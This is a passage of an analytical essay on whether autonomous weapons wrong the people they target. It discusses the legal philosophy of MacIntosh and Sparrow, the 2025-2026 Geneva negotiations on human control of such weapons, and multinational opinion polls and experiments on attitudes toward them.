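This view fits the wording of the law better than the alternatives, but it is weakest on proportionality. Testing whether a machine reaches the right result requires a right result to compare it with, and experienced commanders disagree about how much civilian harm destroying a bridge would justify. The law requires a reasonable judgement, so it is difficult to separate the result from the judging. That gives a decent legal argument for a human decision wherever civilians are at risk, though not for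 an attack on a plain with only tanks on it.

### MacIntosh's case for automating the law

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the values behind the rule of law favour machines. Laws exist so that people live under principles that apply impartially to everyone. Human officials are biased, tired and weak-willed, so the people they govern live partly under the rule of particular men and women. A machine could apply the same principle to everybody. Fallible people would still have to write the program, but they could do so at leisure, with colleagues checking for mistakes and interest groups giving their views, instead of under fire.

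He imagines a country that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use the weapons for revenge. The country might do better to send autonomous weapons programmed to follow its own rules and not to take part in reprisals. This use of the technology is attractive, but the people there would live under rules that a foreign government wrote and could rewrite whenever it liked. Besides impartial enforcement, the rule of law requires that those who make the rules be subject to them and that people have some way to challenge how officials apply them.

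MacIntosh recognizes that his argument depends on what law is. On what he calls the rote conception, law is a set of clear rules that officials apply literally, which a machine could do well. On the deliberation conception, law is a continuing argument about what the rules mean and whether they fit the case, and only the more routine parts, such as parking fines, suit automation. He finds a limit even on the rote conception, because knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it.

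MacIntosh and Lieblich both start from the fact that the machine decides by rules someone fixed beforehand. MacIntosh thinks this protects people from an official's moods, while Lieblich thinks it deprives them of the official's attention. Legal systems usually want both consistency and individual attention, and the balance depends on the subject. They fix speed limits in advance but leave sentencing partly to a judge. The rule that an army may attack enemy combatants but not those who have surrendered is closer to a speed limit, at least once the facts are known, while the rule of proportionality is closer to sentencing. A state that took both writers seriously might let the machine fight tanks in open country but keep a person in charge of any attack that could kill a civilian. The law would still protect the tank crews against error and cruelty, but they would have no clear right to a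 human decision.

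## What states have agreed about human control

If existing law gives the 91 fighters in the valley no clear right to a human decision, governments could still create one by treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in September 2026 they agreed on a text that calls for control and human judgement. Their reason for wanting control matters as much as the wording. If its purpose is to make the weapon obey the law, greater accuracy could replace it, but accuracy could not replace control that an army owes to the people it attacks.

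### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things (A News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Many governments want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

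The protocol on lasers exists mainly to protect soldiers. A soldier may shoot an enemy dead but may not use a laser designed to blind him for life. The Convention already limits what combatants may do to each other, much as Nagel thought morality does. But this limit concerns the injury, and a bullet from the perfect machine does the same damage as a bullet from a rifle, so the 91 would need a new kind of rule about who chooses the victim.

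The CCW has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Human Rights Watch complains in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that some states have used this rule to block progress. Because of this rule, an agreed text includes a reason for human control only if no government objects strongly enough to keep it out. If a text doesn't mention dignity, that doesn't show that most governments reject the idea.

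The parties left the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name consists of government delegations. In 2023 they told it to draw up elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Group's Dutch chair, later summed up its work at a preparatory meeting, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By then the Group had met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that delegates called the rolling text.

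### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December, covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which it defines much as the ICRC defines AWS. It would prohibit systems that cannot comply with IHL, and any use of a system whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For everything else it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it describes as needed to ensure compliance with international law, in particular IHL. States should provide this control through several measures:

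- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and ensures "due regard for ethical considerations"
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- safeguards against the system significantly changing its own mission parameters
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables or destroys itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects", to reduce the danger to civilians.

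The officer in the valley could comply with nearly all of this without anyone having to choose any of the 91. She could consider the law, set the valley as the perimeter, limit the machine to two hours and 100 strikes, and keep an off switch.

The one difficulty is the phrase "military objects", which, read literally, would keep the machine from attacking people at all. But the phrase appears in the last of five recommended measures, which would be an odd place for so large a ban. The stated purpose is to protect civilians, and the draft's list of prohibitions does not include attacks on combatants.

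The limit on the number of engagements could give the officer chances to end an attack early. Suppose she allows ten strikes at a time. The machine would have to stop nine times before it had killed all 91, and each time she would have to decide whether to continue the attack. She might see that the fighters were beaten and call it off. However, the draft sets no number, and even a limit of one strike would not require her to know whom that strike would kill.

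The draft's reference to ethics comes closer than any other part to the idea that an army owes something to the person it attacks. It doesn't specify which considerations count, so a commander could give due regard to dignity and still judge the machine the best choice because it would spare the villagers. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists the separation of legal from ethical obligations among the revisions to the rolling text. The December draft also restates the Martens clause, which doesn't specify a human role either.

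The UN General Assembly gave similar reasons in its December 2025 resolution. It stressed the role of humans in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability" and so that states comply with international law. Ethical perspectives appear only in the resolution's lists of things for states to consider. The Assembly also recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians better in certain circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with the view that delegating a killing is always wrong.

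### The dispute over "control and human judgment"

In its final week, the Group argued about the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". "Human" describes both nouns in the first phrase but only "judgment" in the second, so control might then include a technical limit, such as software that stops the weapon from leaving a set area.

A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows why some delegations wanted the change. Israel thought the old phrase could lead people to think it required continuing human control over the weapon while it operates. It argued that people can exercise judgement through a system's design and operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. The United Kingdom agreed with the change because it regards human control as only one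 of several kinds of control that legal compliance may require. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Human Rights Watch's delegate Bonnie Docherty, whose statement appears in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), wanted "human" attached to both words.

One proposal under discussion would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and gave the example of an air-defence system with only seconds to stop an incoming threat. The objection is strong against a rule for all autonomous weapons but weak against a rule for weapons that attack people. Fighters on foot do not usually arrive within seconds, and an army can slow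 down a machine that is too fast for its supervisor.

The ICRC, a leading advocate of new rules, told the meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It regards this requirement as part of existing law, because users of any weapon have to be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects. This kind of control doesn't involve choosing each target, and the officer with the perfect machine can exercise it better than an officer with artillery can.

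Panama spoke of a dangerous moral red line, which sounds more like a claim about respect, but it then argued that distinction, proportionality and precautions need a great deal of human reasoning, and that someone must be legally responsible for a war crime. Perfect discrimination would remove much of the first reason, and legal responsibility does not require anyone to select each target.

### The report of September 2026

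The Group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the formal date of adoption is 4 September. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The main changes that affect the human role are as follows.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
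| Purpose | Compliance with international law, in particular IHL | Compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, as the chair describes it; with IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |

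Other evidence supports what Human Rights Watch reports about ethics. On 1 September, Docherty welcomed a paragraph under which a human would assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations, so the reference to ethics must have been removed in the last few days. Austria complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. When the chair presented the report at that meeting, he described control and human judgement as required to ensure legal compliance and did not mention an ethical purpose.

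It is less clear why the reference to ethical considerations was removed. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. A government might object to ethical considerations because it rejects them, finds them too vague, or fears that lawyers will later turn them into obligations. Removing the reference makes little difference to who selects the target, since the December draft did not require a person to do that either. But the clause would have given a commander some reason to consider more than whether an attack is lawful, such as whether the machine should spare conscripts who are running away. Without it, an officer can comply with the text by considering only the law.

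Human Rights Watch's claim about the narrower law is more doubtful. On 3 September the chair explained that he had aligned the clause with the Convention's preamble, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He later described the law as international law "applicable in armed conflict", which Bangladesh and Panama had argued during the session can include more than IHL. Israel had wanted the clause to refer only to IHL, to keep out obligations from other branches of law. If the chair's description is exact, the wording leaves some room to argue that human rights law applies too. That matters to the 91 because the right to life is one of the few parts of existing law that might impose a duty to consider each of them.

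The Group also refined its definition of an autonomous weapon. Under the December draft, a weapon could be autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record how delegations understood a new phrase, "specific group of targets". They took it to mean a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified, and not a category within which the system chooses. This implies that a weapon sent against an identified formation may fall outside the definition, while one sent against enemy fighters in general remains within it.

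On this reading, the officer is using an autonomous weapon if she sends the machine against any fighter in the valley, but she may not be if she has identified the mortar company by the mill and sends the machine against that company alone. This distinction makes moral sense to someone who thinks a person must know which opponents she is attacking and why. It makes less sense to someone who thinks a person must make a separate judgement about each man, because nobody considers the company's members individually in either case.

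Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law, and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also holds that the work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey's statement does not settle what the text means for other states, but because the report needed Turkey's agreement, it is difficult to claim that all the parties accepted a new duty.

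Delegations were cautious even about a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed it, explaining that some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. France reminded other delegations that the Group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. States could not agree to stop making weapons that they may not use, so it is unsurprising that they did not agree to give enemy soldiers a new protection against lawful ones.

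### What governments want from human control

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It considered existing international law sufficient and said autonomous weapons have advantages that can serve humanitarian law. It also called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide its form. This position is coherent if the reason for control is compliance, because states may achieve compliance in different ways. It would be much harder to defend if human control were a right of the people under attack, because the attacking state could then decide how much of it they received.

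The United States also prefers flexible language, and its delegates have consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets the American standard that weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts that American delegates helped to draft the eleven guiding principles the Group adopted in 2019, which hold that human responsibility cannot pass to machines.

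The word "appropriate" lets the level of judgement vary with the weapon and the situation, which is sensible if the same rule has to cover a gun that shoots down missiles and a machine that hunts infantry. Exercising judgement over the use of force also doesn't require a decision about each target. An officer who studies the valley, understands the machine and decides to launch it has exercised judgement, and a department could reasonably find the level appropriate. The standard therefore protects the 91 only from careless use.

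By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. A year earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states behind a joint statement calling for negotiations on the rolling text. Austria, one of the most active supporters, insists that humans must always remain in control and fears that different national interpretations will undermine international law. Someone who cared only about accuracy could share that fear, because without common rules each army would decide for itself when a machine was accurate enough.

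China welcomed the report and wanted a mandate that all sides could accept. The United Kingdom responded similarly and stressed that the work should stay within the CCW. Neither statement commits its government to a view about respect for the people under attack, and nor does most of what other diplomats said about the report. They were trying to agree on a text, and a delegate who believes that killing by machine violates dignity has little reason to press the point if doing so would prevent agreement.

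### The Review Conference and the proposed ban on targeting people

The parties' Review Conference, held every five years, began on 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak reports in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

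The result is a two-year mandate for the Group to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to immediate negotiations. Both reactions seem fair, because the parties have moved from listing elements to developing an instrument, but any government can still block one it dislikes.

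Votes in the General Assembly, where no government has a veto, give a better idea of what most states want. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour of the 2025 resolution, and the ICRC noted that 163 supported a call in the Assembly's First Committee in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument. These large majorities favour making rules, but the votes do not show what states want the rules to protect. The 2025 resolution only called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". A government could vote for that because it fears an arms race, distrusts the machines, or thinks killing by machine is wrong in itself.

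The ICRC has made the proposal that would do the most for the 91, a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want such a ban. The ICRC first recommended it in 2021, citing ethical considerations and the need to uphold the rules that protect civilians and people *hors de combat*. A perfectly accurate machine would remove the second ground but not the first, so the ICRC's ban has a basis that the Group's text apparently lacks.

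The ICRC would also limit the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective because of what it is, whereas a school becomes one only if, for example, soldiers use it as a headquarters. The ICRC based this restriction on accuracy, telling the Group in September that a weapon limited this way would be much less likely to hit something that turned out to be civilian.

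The two proposals work well together to prevent mistakes, but less well to respect everyone in the valley. If 12 of the 91 fighters are inside four tanks and the other 79 are on foot, a machine could lawfully destroy the tanks and kill the 12, but could not fire at any of the 79. That difference is reasonable if the aim is to avoid errors, because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter. But if an army owes an individual judgement to each person it kills, it denies that judgement to the tank crews just as it would to the men on foot if a machine fired at them.

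The ICRC could reply that the machine has compared a tank, not a human being, with a target profile, so it has not reduced the crew to data. That is true, and it may satisfy people who object to machines classifying human beings. It would not satisfy Asaro, who wants a human to judge every use of lethal force. To give crews the human judgment he thinks they are owed, states would have to extend the ban to attacks on vehicles with people inside, including many of the warships and aircraft that militaries most want autonomous weapons to attack.

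## Public attitudes and the argument that these weapons express disrespect

Campaigners for a treaty often point out that most people oppose autonomous weapons. That gives governments a practical reason to support a ban, and lawyers dispute whether it is also evidence of the "public conscience" in the Martens clause. Sparrow thinks public opposition can also help make the use of these weapons disrespectful. If he is right, an opinion poll could be evidence about whether the perfect machine wrongs the 91 fighters in the valley.

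### Disrespect as a matter of shared meaning

Sparrow needs this argument because his stronger one fails if the machine is only the officer's tool. He argues that even then, her relation to the man she kills may be one of disrespect. Following Nagel, he holds that respect is partly a matter of convention, meaning shared social understandings rather than formal rules. He claims that most people already feel strongly that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect for the value of his life and treats him like vermin. If so, an officer who sends one expresses that disrespect, presumably whatever her private feelings.

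Sparrow's main analogy is with the treatment of corpses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime, and Sparrow thinks it is wrong because of the contempt it expresses. Convention determines how people express respect or contempt, much as a language determines which words are insults, so what counts as mutilation may change over time. But he says the duty to respect the enemy's dead is deeper and much less likely to change.

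Defenders of AWS point out that a Hellfire missile does the same thing to a man whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow replies that if the autonomous aircraft is the officer's means of killing, then the whole aircraft is her weapon, and choosing it can express something that the explosion does not. He also sees no need to wait to see how the weapons perform before banning them, because he objects to their use, not their effects.

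The analogy shows that an act can wrong someone without hurting him. It is less helpful for deciding what an army should do when respecting a convention means giving up something important. Soldiers give up almost nothing by leaving corpses alone, but an officer who decides against using the imperfect machine sends a crew that will kill 38 civilians, when the machine would have killed 19.

### How much a convention weighs

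Jenkins and Purves accept that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it. But they point out that many things influence public opinion, only some of which bear on what is right, and they don't think ethicists should let that aversion decide the matter when no robust moral distinction supports it.

A 2022 reply to Sparrow argues that a convention can carry moral weight without a good argument behind it, though a bad enough argument can disqualify it. Suppose an enemy nation believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks its opponents not to use ammunition containing it. If other ammunition works as well, the opponents have some moral reason to use it, even if the belief is mere superstition. But a request to be killed only by people of a certain race would carry no weight, because it rests on a racist ideal.

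On this view, following a convention is a symbolic form of respect. It rests on a deeper respect for persons, which also supports duties that often matter more, such as preventing deaths. An army would be free to use copper if that could end the war sooner and with much less suffering. Likewise, revulsion at autonomous weapons would be a real but fairly weak reason not to use them.

The copper example may make the argument from convention look weaker than it is, because using a copper bullet does not normally express anything about the person it hits. Spitting in a prisoner's face is also insulting only by convention, yet it seriously wrongs the prisoner. Most people would still let a guard do it if that were the only way to save 19 villagers. The argument is therefore most likely to settle the choice between the machine and the crew when both are equally accurate, since even a weak reason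 can then favour the crew.

### Whose attitudes count, and for how long

A country whose people see nothing wrong with autonomous weapons might send one against an army whose people regard their use as the worst possible insult. Sparrow's appeal to shared understandings does not settle whose understanding matters. The victim's seems the natural choice, but an attacker who has never heard of a convention expresses little by breaking it. An attacker who does know of it has a poor excuse in saying that nobody at home would mind. The same weapon might then be disrespectful in one war and not in another, so the case for a worldwide ban requires an attitude shared almost everywhere.

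Sparrow accepts that attitudes may change. In a note, he writes that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to robots that kill, as they got used to artillery and submarines, and his argument would no longer hold. He suspects that if a ban succeeds, outrage at killing by robots will grow, because people will want to keep the distinction between "us" and "them".

If the objection depends on public attitudes, a government could weaken it by continuing to use the weapons, and remove it once nobody minded. Sparrow can reply that the early victims would still have been wronged, just as a word that is harmless today may have been a grave insult a century ago. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people killed after attitudes changed would be wronged too.

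The argument from convention therefore depends on whether people feel revulsion, how widely they share it, and whether it concerns respect. Surveys can help establish these facts, but they cannot show that an attitude is justified. For example, if a poll found that 90% of a country's people wanted to be killed only by members of their own race, that would still be no reason to comply with their preference.

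### What the polls asked

Sparrow's evidence was a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons, including 39% of adults who were strongly opposed. Carpenter adds on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that a majority of the military personnel in her survey were opposed, and that people who were unsure leaned towards precaution. But someone may oppose the weapons without feeling revulsion, because she distrusts the software, opposes war in general or fears an arms race. And an attitude that nearly half the population doesn't share is much less of a convention than the rule against mutilating corpses.

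Larger polls followed, including one in which the polling company Ipsos questioned 18,795 people in 26 countries (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). According to Human Rights Watch (2019), which was campaigning for a ban, this poll took place in 2018, and Ipsos had polled 23 of the same countries in 2017. Ipsos described weapons capable of "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", contrasted them with drones whose targets humans choose, and asked people how they felt about the use of the autonomous weapons in war.

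| Country | Oppose | Support | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60% | 32% | 1,001 |
| Great Britain | 54% | 21% | 1,001 |
| United States | 52% | 24% | 1,000 |
| Brazil | 46% | 36% | 1,003 |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | 500 |
| India | 37% | 50% | 576 |
| All 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 18,795 |

Opposition was common but not universal. More Indians supported the weapons than opposed them, and Israelis were evenly divided. In the United States and Britain, about a quarter of people took neither side. Someone who bases a worldwide ban on shared understandings of respect has to explain why the Indian answers do not matter, or give up the argument from convention and argue that what respect requires does not depend on what people think.

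In its 2020 survey, Ipsos asked opponents of the weapons for their reasons. About 66% of them agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might malfunction. Since 61% of all respondents were opposed, around 40% of the whole sample both opposed the weapons and gave the moral reason. That is a large minority, but not the "most people" in Sparrow's argument. The moral answer is also rather uninformative, because it doesn't explain why respondents think the weapons are wrong.

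The way a survey question describes the machine can affect the answers. *How to Engage the Public* (2015), a paper on surveys about the ethics of armed robots, warns that a question may arouse moral emotions before people have considered the issue, and may lead them to think of the robot as a person. The second effect is a particular problem for Sparrow, who thinks popular worry about "killer robots" treats the robot as the killer. If the revulsion depends on that description, it might weaken once people think of the officer as the killer, and his argument from convention has to cover that case.

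*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) summarises research on how people judge machines that make life-and-death decisions. Many people are willing to judge such decisions morally, and when asked how a machine should decide, they apply the same norms to it as to a human being. This counts somewhat against the idea that ordinary people think only humans may decide to kill. If they thought so, we might expect them to say that the machine should not be deciding at all.

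### Military need

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested whether opposition to autonomous weapons depends on circumstances. He asked a version of Carpenter's question, but told some participants to assume that the weapons would protect American troops from attack, or that they would be more effective than the alternatives. Opposition weakened substantially when the weapons offered more military benefit than the other options.

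Carpenter objected that these additions prompted people to make favourable assumptions about the weapons. Horowitz replied on the Duck of Minerva blog that if support had still not risen, that would have been especially strong evidence of public opposition. He also wanted researchers to test moral and humanitarian arguments on both sides, and to compare attitudes to autonomous weapons with attitudes to other weapons.

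Carpenter's question better measures what people think before anyone has argued with them, while Horowitz's is a better guide to what they might accept in a war. Neither experiment settles whether the weapons are disrespectful, because a person may think that sending a robot insults the enemy and still want her own country's soldiers to survive.

Rivalry seems to have a similar effect. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. But opinions changed when people were asked to suppose that another country was developing such weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). "AI-enabled" covers much more than autonomous targeting, so the poll is only indirect evidence about attitudes to AWS. It is also easier to support having a weapon, perhaps as a deterrent,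 than to support using it.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, come closest to testing whether opposition depends on accuracy. In June 2022, they recruited 999 Americans through the online survey platform Prolific. Participants all read about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program for the other. Participants also read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents.

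The researchers then divided people at random into five groups. One group learned nothing more. Two groups read that, according to data from earlier operations, the two drones were equally likely to misidentify civilians, and one of these groups also read about responsibility. Of the remaining two groups, one read that the data showed the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to misidentify civilians, and the other read that it was much more likely to. Everyone had to choose a drone.

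| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No comparison | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the pilot | About 60% |
| Much higher with the pilot | About 65% |

The last three shares are estimates from the odds ratios that Rosendorf and his colleagues report. A share of 7% means odds of 7 to 93. The odds roughly doubled when people learned that the risks were equal, then rose about tenfold when the autonomous drone had a modest advantage. A bigger advantage made no statistically significant further difference. The rise from 7% to 13% is less certain than the larger rise that followed, because it did not hold up when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population.

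The results help to separate two kinds of opposition. When the risks were equal, about 87% of people still preferred the pilot, so their preference does not seem to depend wholly on which drone makes more mistakes. Most of that preference disappeared once the machine was slightly safer for civilians, but about 35 to 40% still chose the pilot, and the size of the machine's advantage made little difference to them.

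About a third of Americans appeared to have an objection unrelated to accuracy and strong enough to outweigh some civilian deaths, but some of them may not have believed the figures. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who read the same story without any figures put the risk of misidentifying targets at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Someone who already believes this may discount one sentence about earlier operations. However, disbelief cannot explain why people in that survey who thought the risks about equal still tended to prefer the pilot, since they saw no figures.

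The shift towards the machine does not refute Sparrow's argument either. Many people would probably say that a soldier should mutilate a corpse if nothing else would save a village, but mutilation would still be disrespectful, because people can override a convention without abandoning it. The answers fit the 2022 reply fairly well, since most people valued the human decision when it put no additional civilian lives at risk and would give it up when it did.

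Rosendorf and colleagues predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better at telling targets from civilians. This may go too far, because participants who wanted to use neither drone had to choose one in the end, and those who picked the autonomous drone may only have thought it the lesser evil. The experiment also didn't include a weapon that could distinguish perfectly between targets and civilians. Civilians were always at risk, so nobody had to consider whether the insurgents themselves had a complaint.

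### Responsibility and dignity

The group that also read about responsibility was told that officers in the chain of command had to keep the risk down and would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this made no significant difference to their choices. In the group without risk figures, only 8 of 216 people mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice in their own words. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility, but these beliefs did not predict which drone they preferred. People seem to recognise the problem that Sparrow described in 2007 without basing their choice on it. The promise of accountability may also have been too brief to reassure anyone who took the problem seriously.

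To study dignity, the researchers surveyed the original participants again a month later, and 836 responded. Participants rated how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also considered whether an imaginary prison that used an autonomous machine for executions would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Those who scored higher on these questions were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone. But the link was not significant among people who had read that the machine was safer for civilians, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample.

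The questions mix several ideas. Someone could believe that only humans should kill humans because she thinks machines make mistakes, and someone who cares a great deal about the dignity of terrorists may object to both drones. In the survey of 1,037 people, which asked about the comparison more directly, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. None of the participants who explained their choices mentioned dignity or treating people as objects. Many wrote about mistakes, although one thought that killing "needs to be done by human hands" and others said that computers lack compassion.

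These answers count against the view that the public shares the philosophers' objection from dignity. They count slightly less against Sparrow's argument, because people can feel that an act is contemptuous without using the word "dignity", and the 41% may have had something like this in mind. The 71% may also include people who think that death by any drone is undignified. But Sparrow's argument requires the use of a robot to have a recognised meaning that the use of a piloted drone lacks, and most of these Americans do not seem to have recognised one.

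### Other countries

Nearly all the earlier experiments used American participants, and many described the enemy as terrorists, which might have made people less scrupulous. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in *Mind over Metal* in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets. The type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

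For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) commissioned Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. On scales from 1 to 7, people said how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. They also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, including an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The table gives the average answers.

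| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable | The autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 5.43 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.73 | 4.65 |
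| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |

People in every country agreed with the principle, and in most countries they agreed very strongly. The autonomous system was also the least popular of the six uses in every country. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Italians and Spaniards ranked near the top both in condemning autonomous weapons and in accepting this one.

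Part of the gap may arise because between a tenth and a third of people in each country gave no rating for the system, while far fewer declined to judge the principle. People may also think of a defence system as a shield rather than as something that decides who dies, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking weapon would meet more opposition on principle. Or people may believe that humans control the system because humans built it and switched it on. Diplomats in Geneva disagree about whether that counts as control, so it would be unsurprising if the public had not settled the question. Whatever the explanation, people's agreement that humans must keep control is weak evidence of which arrangement they would accept.

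Jungherr and colleagues also looked at what predicts these ratings. People with a principled objection to lethal autonomy rated the autonomous system lower, but their view of AI in general was about four times as strong a predictor. The more someone expected AI to benefit society, the more appropriate they found the weapon. This correlation doesn't establish what causes what. But the ratings are so closely associated with enthusiasm for AI in civilian life that they don't seem to reflect a settled understanding of what enemies owe each other, and they might change as people's experience of ordinary software changes.

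Differences between countries explained only about 5% of the variation in support for the six uses taken together, so nearly all the disagreement about autonomous weapons was among people in the same country. Conventions about corpses, by contrast, differ between societies but are usually shared within each one, which allows an act to have a recognised meaning there.

### Soldiers and people under attack

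The attitudes of the people the machines would attack arguably matter most to Sparrow's argument, but there is much less evidence about them. Carpenter's military respondents belonged to the armed forces of a country more likely to use such weapons than to face them. The nine-country survey included Finland and Taiwan, which have threatening neighbours, but not Israel or any active war zone such as Ukraine. The even split among Israelis in the 2018 poll may reflect a greater sense of danger, though Israel also makes autonomous weapons, and the sample of 500 people was small.

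Sparrow mentions one piece of evidence from people living under attack. The historian Brian Williams argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to Pakistani army operations because the army was much more destructive. Those drones had human pilots, and the people were civilians choosing the smaller danger, much like the Americans who chose the safer machine. Their preference is not evidence of what a fighter would think of being killed by a drone or by the army.

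Most of the experiments also invite participants to take the attacker's side, by having them consider protecting American troops or advising a commander in a force that their own country has joined. A fairer test of whether machine targeting is insulting would reverse the roles. Researchers could tell people that an enemy had killed soldiers from their town, all of them lawful targets, and vary only whether a pilot or a program had selected them. If people were angrier about the program even when both were equally accurate, that would be much better evidence of a convention about respect than a preference for one drone over another.

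Even that experiment would involve an imaginary strike. Participants would learn the error rates from a researcher who has no reason to lie. After a real attack, the government, the enemy and the victims' families would probably give different figures. Psychologists have found that people forgive human mistakes more readily than mistakes by machines, so one well-publicised killing of a family by an autonomous drone might turn many supporters against it, even if pilots had killed more families that year. Fear could increase support in a country that was losing a war.

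## How human decisions over targets work in practice

The experiments on public attitudes asked people to imagine a drone that chose its own targets. Armies have used software to identify or propose targets for decades, and investigators, journalists and psychologists have recorded some of how people use it. Most of this software is decision support, so a person still authorises each attack. The American Patriot air-defence system also has a mode in which it can fire without a person's approval, and in that mode it is an autonomous weapon system (AWS).

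### Patriot batteries in 2003

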